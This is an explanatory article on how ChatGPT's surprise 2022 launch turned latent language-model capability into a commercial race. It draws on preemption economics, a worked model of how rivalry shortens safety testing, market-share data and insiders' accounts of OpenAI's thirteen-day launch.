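# How a surprise consumer launch can turn latent AI capability into a competitive race

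## Latent capability, packaging and what a launch reveals

A surprise launch is the release of a product whose timing or popularity rivals, and often its maker, did not expect. The standard example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. Other companies already had comparable systems, and OpenAI had been selling closely related models to programmers. The launch changed what people knew about demand more than it changed what the technology could do. On a common account, this evidence of demand pushed competitors to release their own systems earlier and spend less time checking them for dangers.

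A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) until it predicts the next word well. A model trained this way can also translate, summarize or answer questions, because a good continuation of a question is often its answer. A chatbot is a product that lets a user exchange messages with such a model. An AI lab, as the industry uses the term, is a company that trains these models. Few companies can afford to do so. OpenAI, which announced itself in December 2015, says it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing.

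### GPT-3 before the public met it

Latent capability is what AI models can already do but no widely used product yet offers. Policy writers now tend to call it a "capability overhang". The Global Governance Institute's *The Capability Overhang* (2026) uses the term for the lag between what models can do and what institutions have absorbed. OpenAI (2026) also uses the term and thinks the overhang is growing.

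GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, is the clearest historical case. OpenAI began selling access to it in June 2020 through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. OpenAI described the interface as "text in, text out" and at first admitted only developers who had asked for access. Microsoft licensed GPT-3 for its own products that September (OpenAI, 2020), so a second large company had the capability two years before ChatGPT. By March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were building on the model, more than 300 applications used it, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) reported that OpenAI dropped the waiting list that November.

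So GPT-3 was publicly known and in use, but people outside the industry encountered it mainly through other firms' products, such as Viable's summaries of customer feedback or Algolia's search tool for publishers and help desks. Few of them ever typed a question to the model directly.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he found this puzzling. Hello-ai-forum's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023) transcribes a January 2023 conversation in which he said that the model for ChatGPT had been in the API for about ten months and that OpenAI kept urging others to build a dialogue product on it, but "people wouldn't quite do it." Capability can stay latent because a company chooses to restrict its use, and OpenAI's own rules are probably part of the explanation here. The company reviewed applications before they went live, and a key factor was how open-ended they were, because OpenAI considered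 tools that produce large amounts of free-form text especially easy to misuse. A general chatbot is among the most open-ended applications possible. OpenAI was still conducting these reviews in January 2022, roughly when the ten months Altman described began.

### What packaging adds

Packaging means the interface, price, access and tuning that turn a capability into a product people use. Tuning is the least visible of these.

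In its raw form, GPT-3 continued text and did not reliably follow instructions. In an example from Fortune (2022), a user asks it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model might well respond with more requests like that one, since a list of such requests is a plausible document. It was also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that, when the original GPT-3 was tested on language-understanding questions, deleting the single word "Answer" from the end of the prompt severely reduced the share of usable replies on most of the datasets.

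OpenAI's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Contractors wrote examples of good responses and then ranked several of the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, and adjusted GPT-3 to produce text that the second model scored highly. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the contractors preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger. The tuning took less than 2% of the computing and data used in the original training, and OpenAI said it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the accompanying research paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, starts from the observation that making a model bigger does not inherently make it better at doing what a user wants.

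People preferred the small model's answers, but that does not show that it could do more. Ye and colleagues came closer to measuring capability by comparing text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned only on good examples, with text-davinci-003, which added training on human rankings. The two scored about the same on most of the nine kinds of task, and text-davinci-003 did worse on two. Ye and colleagues concluded that the ranking step makes replies more human-like without directly improving performance. This result is only suggestive, because most people don't use a chatbot for the kinds of task they tested, such as classifying the sentiment of a movie review.

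The rest of the packaging was simple. ChatGPT was conversational, so users could object or ask follow-up questions. It ran on a web page, required no programming, and was free during what OpenAI (2022) called a research preview. OpenAI made it by tuning a model that had finished training in early 2022, using almost the same methods it had used to tune GPT-3. In the week of ChatGPT's launch, the company also released text-davinci-003 to developers (VentureBeat, 2022). Ye and colleagues later found that OpenAI's chat model and text-davinci-003 performed similarly on most tasks. This is close to a natural experiment, because two models of similar strength came out days apart in different packaging, and the one with a free chat page drew the mass audience.

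Packaging can also add capability. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), tuning elicits a capability if it makes the model more reliable at behavior it could already reach, and creates one if it expands what the model can reach. Knowing which training method was used isn't enough to tell which has happened.

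Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. A rival that already has a comparable model can therefore copy a popular product's packaging far sooner than it could train a model from scratch. When several companies have this latent capability, they can respond to a hit product quickly instead of spending a long time building models first, and they have to decide how much checking to skip.

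### Three kinds of news

Competitors can learn from a launch that the product is possible to build, that a particular rival has built it, and that the public wants it.

Engineers usually learn from papers that something can be built. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, studied how GPT-3 and eight similar models spread from one developer to another. It proposed that leading developers privately discuss the risks of disclosing key algorithmic insights, which makes sense only if competitors learn a lot from what labs publish.

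Demonstrations also show who built a system. By the time ChatGPT launched, Google's sister lab DeepMind had presented Sparrow, a chatbot also trained with human feedback, but had decided against releasing it for security reasons. Google was rolling out its own conversational model, LaMDA, in a test environment. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* mentioned both. Anyone following the field in the fall of 2022 knew that conversational models worked and roughly who had them, but this knowledge had not led to a mass-market chatbot.

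Papers and demonstrations give little idea of how many members of the public will keep using a system. Readers of a paper see test scores, while the audience at a demonstration sees the maker run the system on examples the maker picked. Neither group has to spend time or money to keep using it. Heavy use by a different group doesn't settle the question either. Developers were using GPT-3 to produce 4.5 billion words a day, which showed OpenAI that they wanted it but gave very little indication of whether the general public would want a chatbot.

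A lab's own staff are a poor sample too. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that about 200 people tested ChatGPT before its release, and that OpenAI had to pay them to do it. There were signs of demand in the details, he said, but from further off it did not look like a product people wanted. The staff also had a stronger model, GPT-4, which had finished training around August 2022, and next to it they saw only the older model's flaws. The highest guess in an internal betting pool on first-week users was 100,000, according to reporting quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, which also says ChatGPT reached a million users in five days (Willison, 2023).

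A better private trial might have reduced the error in estimating demand, since even a few unpaid testers who keep returning are informative. But a closed trial prevents people from telling their friends, which is how a free web page can reach millions, and its results stay inside the company. Competitors can respond to revealed demand, meaning demand shown by actual use rather than guessed beforehand, only once they can see it. Even then, the first weeks of data are noisy because sign-ups include people who are only curious as well as those who will keep using the product. Quartz (2025) reported that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week by late 2025, but a competitor deciding what to do in December 2022 had no such figure.

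### From a launch to a race

In Quartz's telling, OpenAI "accidentally started an arms race." Spelled out, that claim is a chain of five steps, and each can fail.

1. A company packages a latent capability and releases it, to the surprise of its rivals.
2. Use at scale reveals demand well above earlier guesses.
3. Rivals raise their estimates of the prize. A rival that had already guessed right has nothing to revise.
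4. Rivals bring their own releases forward. Economists call this preemption: moving earlier than one would otherwise choose, so as not to be beaten by a rival. It requires a model that is nearly ready.
5. Testing time shrinks. This is the period between having a working model and releasing it, which developers use to find and fix dangers. A company in a hurry could also hire more testers, or drop features.

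Higher estimates of the market's size do not necessarily lead to earlier releases. A bigger market gives rivals a reason to enter, but an equal reason to enter with a product that works. They have reason to hurry only if they also believe that releasing first is worth much more than releasing second.

### Whether the race came first

The main rival explanation is that the race was already under way and the launch only made it visible. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has added evidence for this by making internal messages public. Competitive motives predate the company. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if advanced AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

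On October 1, 2022, two months before ChatGPT, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a model of about GPT-3's ability that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it "soon, before Stability or someone else does," referring to Stability AI, a competitor that published its models openly. He wrote that the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money (email reproduced in Willison, 2026). Altman was proposing a nearly textbook case of preemption before any chatbot had revealed mass demand.

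Other exhibits support this. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes 2022 messages in which Mira Murati, then an OpenAI executive, objected to releasing a model "in a couple of weeks at any cost" in response to a rumor about Stability. In October 2022, Altman thought OpenAI had enough leverage to ask new investors not to back competitors. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, who had an incentive to emphasize commercial motives, OpenAI had also been negotiating a $10 billion investment from Microsoft since that summer, and Microsoft wanted OpenAI to reach $100 million in revenue first.

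These documents leave little doubt that OpenAI was competing hard before November 2022, but they are weaker evidence about what it was competing for. The messages concern openly published models, investors and revenue from businesses. None of them shows OpenAI rushing out a consumer chatbot because it expected tens of millions of users, and Brockman's paid testers suggest that it didn't expect them. Both explanations could be partly right. Labs may already have been racing for money and technical leadership, and the launch may have added a second race for the public.

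Forbes reported in February 2023, in a passage Willison quotes, that OpenAI had shelved its chatbot and revived it the previous November, after alternatives to it failed to catch on inside the company and as tools like Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, set off a boom. If that is right, the launch that supposedly began the cascade was partly a reaction to an earlier launch.

Dates distinguish the two explanations better than motives do. If the launch caused the hurry, rivals should have released products earlier than they had planned, and they should have moved their dates up after seeing the usage figures, not just after the announcement. Companies already racing at full speed should have mostly kept the release dates, budgets and testing schedules they had set beforehand. Companies rarely publish such plans, so unless another lawsuit discloses them, the evidence is mostly indirect.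 It includes sudden reorganizations, products with faults that a few more weeks of work would have caught, and the later recollections of executives, who tend to remember their own company as more careful than its rivals.

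## The economics of releasing first

The first-mover premium is the extra value a company gets from releasing first instead of second. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, identifies a substantial premium as the condition that turns competition into a race. How much the race shortens testing depends on the size of the premium, how much safer each month of work makes the product, and what each company expects its rivals to do.

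### Moving just before the other firm

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) gives the standard account of preemption. Two identical firms can each adopt a new technology. Adopting it raises a firm's profits, partly at the other's expense, but the cost of adoption falls over time, so both have a reason to wait. Each firm sees immediately when the other adopts, and neither can commit to a date in advance. For an AI lab, adoption would mean releasing a finished model, and the expected damage from faults that testing has not yet found would take the place of the falling cost.

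*Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* (Hendricks, 1992) restates the model with four profit rates. A firm earns least when only its rival has the new technology, more when neither firm does, still more when both do, and most when it alone does. The model also assumes that adopting first adds more to a firm's profit rate than adopting second. The argument then works backward from the end.

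1. Suppose one firm has adopted. The other no longer has anyone to outguess. It adopts once the extra profit matches what it would save by waiting a little longer.
2. A firm that is thinking of leading can work out that date, so it knows how long it would have the new technology to itself. Leading very early pays badly because adoption costs so much. The payoff rises as the cost falls, then drops because the period alone keeps getting shorter. Somewhere in between is the best date to lead.
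3. At the very start, following pays better than leading. The two payoffs cross before the best date to lead, and between those dates each firm would rather be first than second.
4. Suppose one firm plans to lead on the best date. Its rival does better by adopting a day earlier. The first firm can foresee this, so it plans to move a day before that, and so on. The undercutting stops where the payoffs cross, because a firm that went even earlier would earn less than its follower.

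One firm therefore adopts at the crossing point, and the other waits for the follower's date. Both earn the same amount over the whole period, which Fudenberg and Tirole call rent equalization (a rent is profit above what it takes to keep a firm in the business). The leader earns less than it would have if it could have waited safely for its best date. Each firm is ready to move early because it correctly expects the other to, not because it has misjudged anything or ignored a cost.

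Fudenberg and Tirole show that payoffs do not generally equalize with more than two firms, so that part of the result doesn't carry over directly to a market with half a dozen AI labs, but the temptation to release a day earlier doesn't depend on equal payoffs.

### When firms can afford to wait

In the same model, if a rival would respond to a launch immediately, the leader gets no time alone in the market. Both firms may then do best by waiting until costs are low and adopting together. Fudenberg and Tirole find that this late joint adoption is an equilibrium when the gain from preemption is small enough. Hendricks adds that it is likely when the follower would not delay long. Preemption remains an equilibrium too, so joint waiting requires each firm to expect the other to wait.

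Labs with the same latent capability can quickly copy how a rival packages it as a product. This removes most of the reason to hurry if releasing first earns only a few weeks alone in the market. But releasing first still gives a lasting advantage if early users stay with the first product they try, however fast the rival follows.

Doubt about the rival can also delay adoption. In Hendricks's model, each firm thinks the other may be an imitator, which never goes first but can copy a product once it exists. If the rival lets the crossing point pass without adopting, it looks like an imitator, and the other firm has less need to hurry. An innovator therefore has a reason to act like an imitator for a while. In equilibrium, both innovators wait at first and only later start to adopt at random times.

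The quiet period can be long even when the rival is unlikely to be an imitator. In Hendricks's simplified version, the payoff to leading rises at a steady rate a and the payoff to following at a lower rate b. If q is the chance that the rival is an imitator, the quiet period takes up a fraction q^((a−b)/a) of the time between the crossing point and the best date to lead. If q is 5% and b is four-fifths of a, that fraction is about 55%.

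Some laboratory evidence suggests that preemption isn't automatic. Hendricks cites experiments by McKelvey and Palfrey with the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to grab the larger share of a growing pot. Under standard theory, the first player should grab it immediately, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games. This is weak evidence about companies, because experimental subjects play for small stakes and don't answer to shareholders. In Hendricks's model, a firm that adopts first reveals itself as an innovator. A surprise launch could therefore also end a quiet period by changing what rivals believe about the launching company, even if they learned nothing about demand.

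Waiting can also improve the product. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models two firms that can sell the current version of a technology or keep improving it. For some payoff values, the result is ordinary preemption. For others, the best date to lead comes before leading earns more than following, so neither firm needs to enter earlier to beat the other. In this "maturation equilibrium", one firm enters early with a low-quality product, while the other enters later with a better one and earns more. In the paper's worked case, this requires buyers who differ enough in how much they will pay for quality. Chatbot users plausibly differ in this way, since some pay for subscriptions and others use only free versions. A successful launch could then lead a rival to spend longer on its product.

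### The replacement effect

An established company may also have profits that a new product would destroy. *Product Innovation Incentives* credits Kenneth Arrow with showing in 1962 that a secure monopolist gains less from an invention than a competitive firm would. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new earnings partly replace its existing ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an incumbent earns 8 from its old product and would earn 10 by replacing it with a new one. Releasing the new product would gain the incumbent 2, while a newcomer could gain up to 10. If a rival is about to sell the new product and cut the incumbent's old earnings to 3, releasing first would gain the incumbent 7. An incumbent that judged the market's size correctly all along can therefore still speed up when a rival is about to launch, because holding back no longer protects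 its old business.

Economists disagree about how strongly a threatened incumbent reacts. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum recounts Gilbert and Newbery's 1982 argument that the incumbent has the greater incentive to invent and will patent early to keep rivals out. Their proof assumed that invention is predictable, and Reinganum re-examined the claim for cases in which it isn't. Dutta and colleagues find another reason an incumbent may go first. When the later, better product earns more, both firms want to enter late, and a newcomer can pass up its own best early date, leaving the incumbent to enter first with the weaker product.

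The best measurement comes from Igami's (2013) *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, a study of hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established firms had strong incentives to preempt rivals and a substantial cost advantage, yet they adopted new generations of drives later than entrants did. Igami estimates that the fear of losing sales of their existing products explains at least 51% of the gap. Disk drives are very different from chatbots, but the result is a reason not to assume that an incumbent will race just because it can.

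### A worked example

An invented example shows how demand and rivalry combine. Two labs hold the same finished model, and t is the number of months they have tested it. V is the value of the whole market. A lab that releases first after t months earns

0.6·V·e^(−0.01t) − 40·e^(−t/6)

and the other lab, which follows at once, earns

0.4·V·e^(−0.01t).

The factor e^(−0.01t) reduces the value of the market by about 1% for each month of delay. The last term in the first formula is the expected cost of accidents, which the first releaser bears in full. It starts at 40, in the same units as V, and falls by about 15% a month as testing finds faults. The first-mover premium is the difference between the two shares, or 20% of the market.

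By the undercutting argument, a lab releases as soon as leading pays as well as following. That happens when the premium equals the expected accident cost:

0.2·V·e^(−0.01t) = 40·e^(−t/6), so t = ln(200/V) / 0.157.

A single owner of both labs would have no rival to preempt, so it would choose t to maximize V·e^(−0.01t) − 40·e^(−t/6), which gives t = ln(667/V) / 0.157. The table compares a market that everyone thinks is small with one ten times larger.

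| | V = 10 | V = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals release in month | 19.1 | 4.4 |
| Single owner releases in month | 26.8 | 12.1 |
| Testing time lost to rivalry (months) | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Expected accident cost with rivals | 1.7 | 19.1 |
| Expected accident cost with a single owner | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| Accident cost added by rivalry | 1.2 | 13.8 |

When the estimate of V rises from 10 to 100, the rivals release 14.7 months earlier. So does the single owner, because waiting now gives up ten times as much. Shorter testing after a hit launch therefore does not by itself show that rivalry is doing damage. Attributing the whole change in a company's schedule after the launch to the race will overstate the effect of competition.

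Rivalry shortens testing by 7.7 months in both markets. In the smaller market, the lost testing would have taken place between months 19 and 27, when the model is already fairly safe and further testing removes little danger. In the larger market, it would have taken place between months 4 and 12, when the expected accident cost is still high and falling fast. Rivalry therefore adds more than eleven times as much expected accident cost in the larger market.

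The labs hurry because each of them might lose first place, but they don't benefit from it themselves. With V at 100, each earns about 38.3 under preemption. Each would earn about 41.6 if they could bind themselves to release in month 12.1 and share the proceeds and the accident cost equally. A lab certain of being first would wait even longer, until month 15.4, because it would collect only 60% of the market while paying for every accident.

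Suppose both labs believe that V is 10, and one releases in month 19.1. Use of the product then shows that V is 100. This news comes too late to affect the current round, because one lab has already released and, in the example, the other follows at once anyway. It affects the next model, which the labs will test for 4.4 months instead of 19.1. If real companies behave this way, shorter testing of later models would be the clearest sign of a cascade. A quick copy of the original product would be much weaker evidence, since rivals already had an incentive to copy it.

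A launch starts a race only if competitors could still win the next round. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a follower will drop out of a patent race if the leader can be sure of staying ahead, but will keep competing if it might overtake the leader, for example by finishing an early stage of the research first. A launch that revealed both great demand and an unbeatable lead could therefore discourage competitors. Several labs with similar latent capability are more likely to compete to build the next model.

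### Who pays for an accident

The example simplifies by attributing every accident to the first lab to release, which is doubtful in practice. A second lab that releases an equally untested model can also cause accidents, and much of the harm from either model could fall on people with no stake in the labs, such as fraud victims.

If half of the accident cost falls on outsiders, the first releaser counts only 20 of the original 40. The rivals then release in month 14.7 instead of 19.1 when V is 10, and as soon as the model is finished, without testing, when V is 100. The single owner also releases earlier, in month 7.7 instead of 12.1, so a monopoly would not solve the problem of harm to outsiders.

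An accident can also hurt the lab that didn't cause it, for instance if the public turns against chatbots in general. Suppose an accident hurts both labs equally, whoever released first. The expected harm is then the same whether a lab leads or follows, so releasing first is always better than releasing second. Each lab keeps moving its planned release ahead of the other's until they reach month zero. Both still expect accidents to hurt them, so they have a common interest in caution, but neither has a reason to be cautious alone.

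*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the extreme case, a disaster that permanently ends every firm's profits. Two firms keep advancing a technology, and the risk depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. A firm wants to continue as long as the proportional growth in its profits exceeds the chance of disaster. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, they always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if it kept wrongly believing its rival was about to stop. That upper limit can be higher when firms take longer to notice that a rival has stopped.

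In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from developing the technology, whereas the worked example concerns when to release it. The firms in the model also count only their own lost profits. A disaster that killed people outside the industry would be much worse than that loss, so even the monopolist could develop the technology further than is good for everyone else.

### How long a first-mover premium lasts

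The example assumes that the first lab keeps 60% of the market forever. If the shares were instead 53% and 47%, a premium of 6%, the rivals would release in the same month as the single owner. Below 6%, they would release later than the owner, each hoping that the other would take the risk. Whether rivalry shortens testing therefore depends partly on how loyal chatbot users are.

ChatGPT's share of use fell sharply in 2025 and 2026. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows its share of visits to generative AI websites dropping from about 76% in June 2025 to roughly 53% in May 2026, while Google's Gemini rose from under 9% to 27–28%. Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026) show a similar fall in ChatGPT's share among phone apps, from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% about a year later. At the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of global users, Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%,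 according to Sensor Tower figures in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*.

Other data show a much more durable lead. The analytics firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of website and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Some of the gap comes from counting sessions rather than users. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week counts as a user of both, but adds far more sessions to ChatGPT. However, Similarweb also counts visits, and its figure is far lower. That figure covers only websites and an earlier month, but these differences may not fully explain the discrepancy.

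A company's business can also grow while its market share shrinks. Sensor Tower (2026) reported that ChatGPT reached one billion monthly app users in May 2026, and projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of the year, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) looked at how use of existing models changed when a new one came out. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose quickly after its release, without a drop in use of any comparable model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have drawn users mainly from earlier versions of Claude Sonnet. If late entrants can find new customers this easily, releasing second is less of a disadvantage than the idea of a race implies.

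Awan, Munaf and Noor surveyed chatbot users in late 2025 for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which chatbots they used, 82.4% used at least two. Most of those who had changed their main chatbot had left ChatGPT, including 18 of the 21 who moved to Gemini. But people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who came to it from a competitor. Awan and colleagues attribute this to habit. It could also be selection, because people who try ChatGPT first and dislike it may leave. The researchers recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit, whose members are probably more willing than most people to try something new.

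The general public's use is less evenly spread across chatbots. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of American adults said they ever used ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Gemini and 6% for Claude.

Personal history may also tie users to a product. One participant in *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study of people who use several chatbots, stayed with Gemini for hobbies because it already had information about their love of birds, and teaching Claude the same things would have been "just too annoying." Switching should get harder as chatbots store more about their users, so the premium could become more durable than in 2022. It still has limits, since ChatGPT's daily uninstall rate rose 200% in a month after OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of Defense, according to EMARKETER's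 *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*.

These figures suggest that releasing first brings an advantage that shrinks over time. Among users of ChatGPT and Gemini alone, Sensor Tower's numbers imply a split of about 63 to 37, close to the 60 to 40 in the invented example. That split also reflects product quality, OpenAI's fame and Google's ability to promote Gemini through its other services, and nobody has separated these from the effect of being first.

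The premium companies expected from releasing first explains their past decisions better than the premium they actually received. According to Awan and colleagues, early predictions that a single platform would dominate proved wrong. An executive who believed those predictions would have hurried as if the premium were very large.

### Trading safety for speed

In the examples so far, a lab becomes safer only by waiting. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who choose their level of safety directly. They are racing to build the first transformative AI, a much larger prize than a chatbot market, but the trade-off is similar.

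Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

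Suppose that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds a risk ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(e·n), and if that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. Safety improves as μ grows, because skill then decides the race and cutting safety gains little.

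Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

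In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. The percentages mean little because they depend on an arbitrary scale for capability.

A surprise launch could change several of these quantities at once. Rivals learn how capable the launching company is, and new competitors may enter. If companies conclude that second place is worth little, the effect is the same as more enmity. The model has no separate term for demand, so a bigger prize would not affect safety in the model unless it changed the relative value of winning and losing.

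Armstrong and colleagues' model is static, as Fudenberg and Koh point out: each team chooses its safety once and can't respond to what the others do. It also predicts less safety than the worked example when two labs are equally capable. When every team can see all capabilities, the winner's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a winner with no lead takes no precautions. In the worked example, two equal labs still test for 4.4 months even in the large market, because the harm from a disaster falls on the first releaser and a lab can avoid it by coming second. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is equally bad for the losers, so a team gains nothing by letting a reckless rival win.

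## OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022, about two weeks after deciding to. Most employees who guessed how many people would use it put the number at 50,000 or fewer. Several of the people who built it have since described the decision on the record, and in May 2026 two former directors testified about the launch under oath. OpenAI's motive is less well documented, and the claim that it hurried to beat a competitor comes mostly from anonymous sources.

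### A chatbot OpenAI nearly dropped

The fullest account is The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, from December 2024, based on interviews with four people who worked on ChatGPT. They trace it to WebGPT, a December 2021 project to build a tool that could search the internet and write answers. The team liked WebGPT's conversational interface and put a similar one on GPT-3.5, the successor to GPT-3. They called the result "Chat with GPT-3.5".

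At first, OpenAI used chat mainly as a way to train models. Kahn (2023) explains in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that the company wanted to improve its language models with human feedback, and dialogue supplies it constantly because people's replies show whether the last answer was good. The team started building in early 2022.

Early signs of demand were poor. OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference that year and got almost no reaction. The team then gave a prototype to about 50 friends and family members, and Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, emailed each of them daily to ask how it was going. Liam Fedus, a researcher on the team, recalls that about 10%, or roughly five people, used it daily. Two of them were startup founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day, according to their friend Christina Kim, another researcher.

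The team later decided that these few heavy users had been a sign of lasting appeal. At the time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, noticed the other testers, telling Kahn that people hadn't embraced the chatbot as OpenAI had hoped because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. (Brockman's later recollection of some 200 paid testers may refer to a different trial.) Both readings were reasonable, since a few devoted users among many indifferent ones could mean either a niche product or a mass product that most people haven't yet learned to use, and five people are too few to tell which.

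Forbes reported that OpenAI shelved the general chatbot when it turned to expert chatbots for particular professions. It had trouble with those too, partly because it lacked the right data. Nolan's *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'* places the shelving around the time that Stable Diffusion took off after its August release. Brockman described the eventual return to the general chatbot as almost a Hail Mary, meaning a desperate last attempt. He has said much of this on the record, so the near-cancellation is one of the better-supported parts of the story.

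### The case for waiting

By November 2022, OpenAI had a much better model close to release. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) cites three people with knowledge of the company who said it planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. A chatbot built on the older model would look weak within months. Kim and Fedus also remember colleagues who wanted to wait for a more polished product. Others wanted to narrow it to a tool for meetings, writing or coding. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, argued for keeping it general.

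Two failures at Meta strengthened the case for delay. Its chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier. Then Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific work, and withdrew it after three days because it generated false research. Galactica had just gone offline when OpenAI was making its decision.

Competitors also learn from a failed launch. Galactica showed that the public could turn on a language model within days if it stated falsehoods fluently, which GPT-3.5 also did. Under the preemption models, this should have raised OpenAI's estimate of the risk of an early release and led it to test for longer. The warning did affect the team's expectations. Kim says they thought the public would respond to ChatGPT with either total indifference or active contempt. But they still released it, and on a shorter schedule than the one they had been following for GPT-4.

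### Why OpenAI went ahead

Fedus and Kim say that Schulman had the deciding vote, and that he and Altman both thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said in Heaven's March 2023 oral history, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the company saw the release partly as a way to fix the technology's flaws by collecting feedback from the public.

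Roose's anonymous sources also mention feedback, but say some executives feared rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. A 2025 article in The Atlantic, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, likewise reports that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market. The competitor was reportedly Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI employees, which had an unreleased chatbot.

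The sources who gave their names mostly say OpenAI wanted to learn from users, while the reports that it feared a rival come from anonymous sources. Neither group is disinterested. The four people who spoke to The Verge still worked at OpenAI and had little reason to say its greatest success was rushed. The anonymous sources may have grievances, or may have seen only part of the discussion. OpenAI declined to comment to Roose.

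The best corroboration of the anonymous account is Altman's email of October 1, 2022, about releasing a different model before Stability AI could. He wrote it about six weeks before the order to release a chatbot, when nobody knew how that launch would turn out. The email makes the account much easier to believe, though it doesn't prove that he reasoned the same way in November.

Money may also have mattered. Kahn notes that a cynic might connect the launch with OpenAI's fundraising. OpenAI says the timing was a coincidence.

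### Thirteen days of preparation

In mid-November, according to Roose, an executive told staff that they would release a free chatbot in two weeks, which surprised employees who had spent the year working toward GPT-4. ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. Lenny's Newsletter, introducing an interview with Turley, puts the time from decision to launch at ten days. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the OpenAI podcast that there was "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI's leaders ordered the work in mid-November but kept the option of cancelling the launch.

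The team canceled its Thanksgiving plans. Kim says much of the system already existed but nobody had tested its security vulnerabilities, so the team concentrated on red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find ways to make it misbehave. According to the Atlantic article, some employees were nervous that the company was rushing out an unfinished product. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realize the launch had happened, according to an earlier Atlantic report quoted by Willison (2023).

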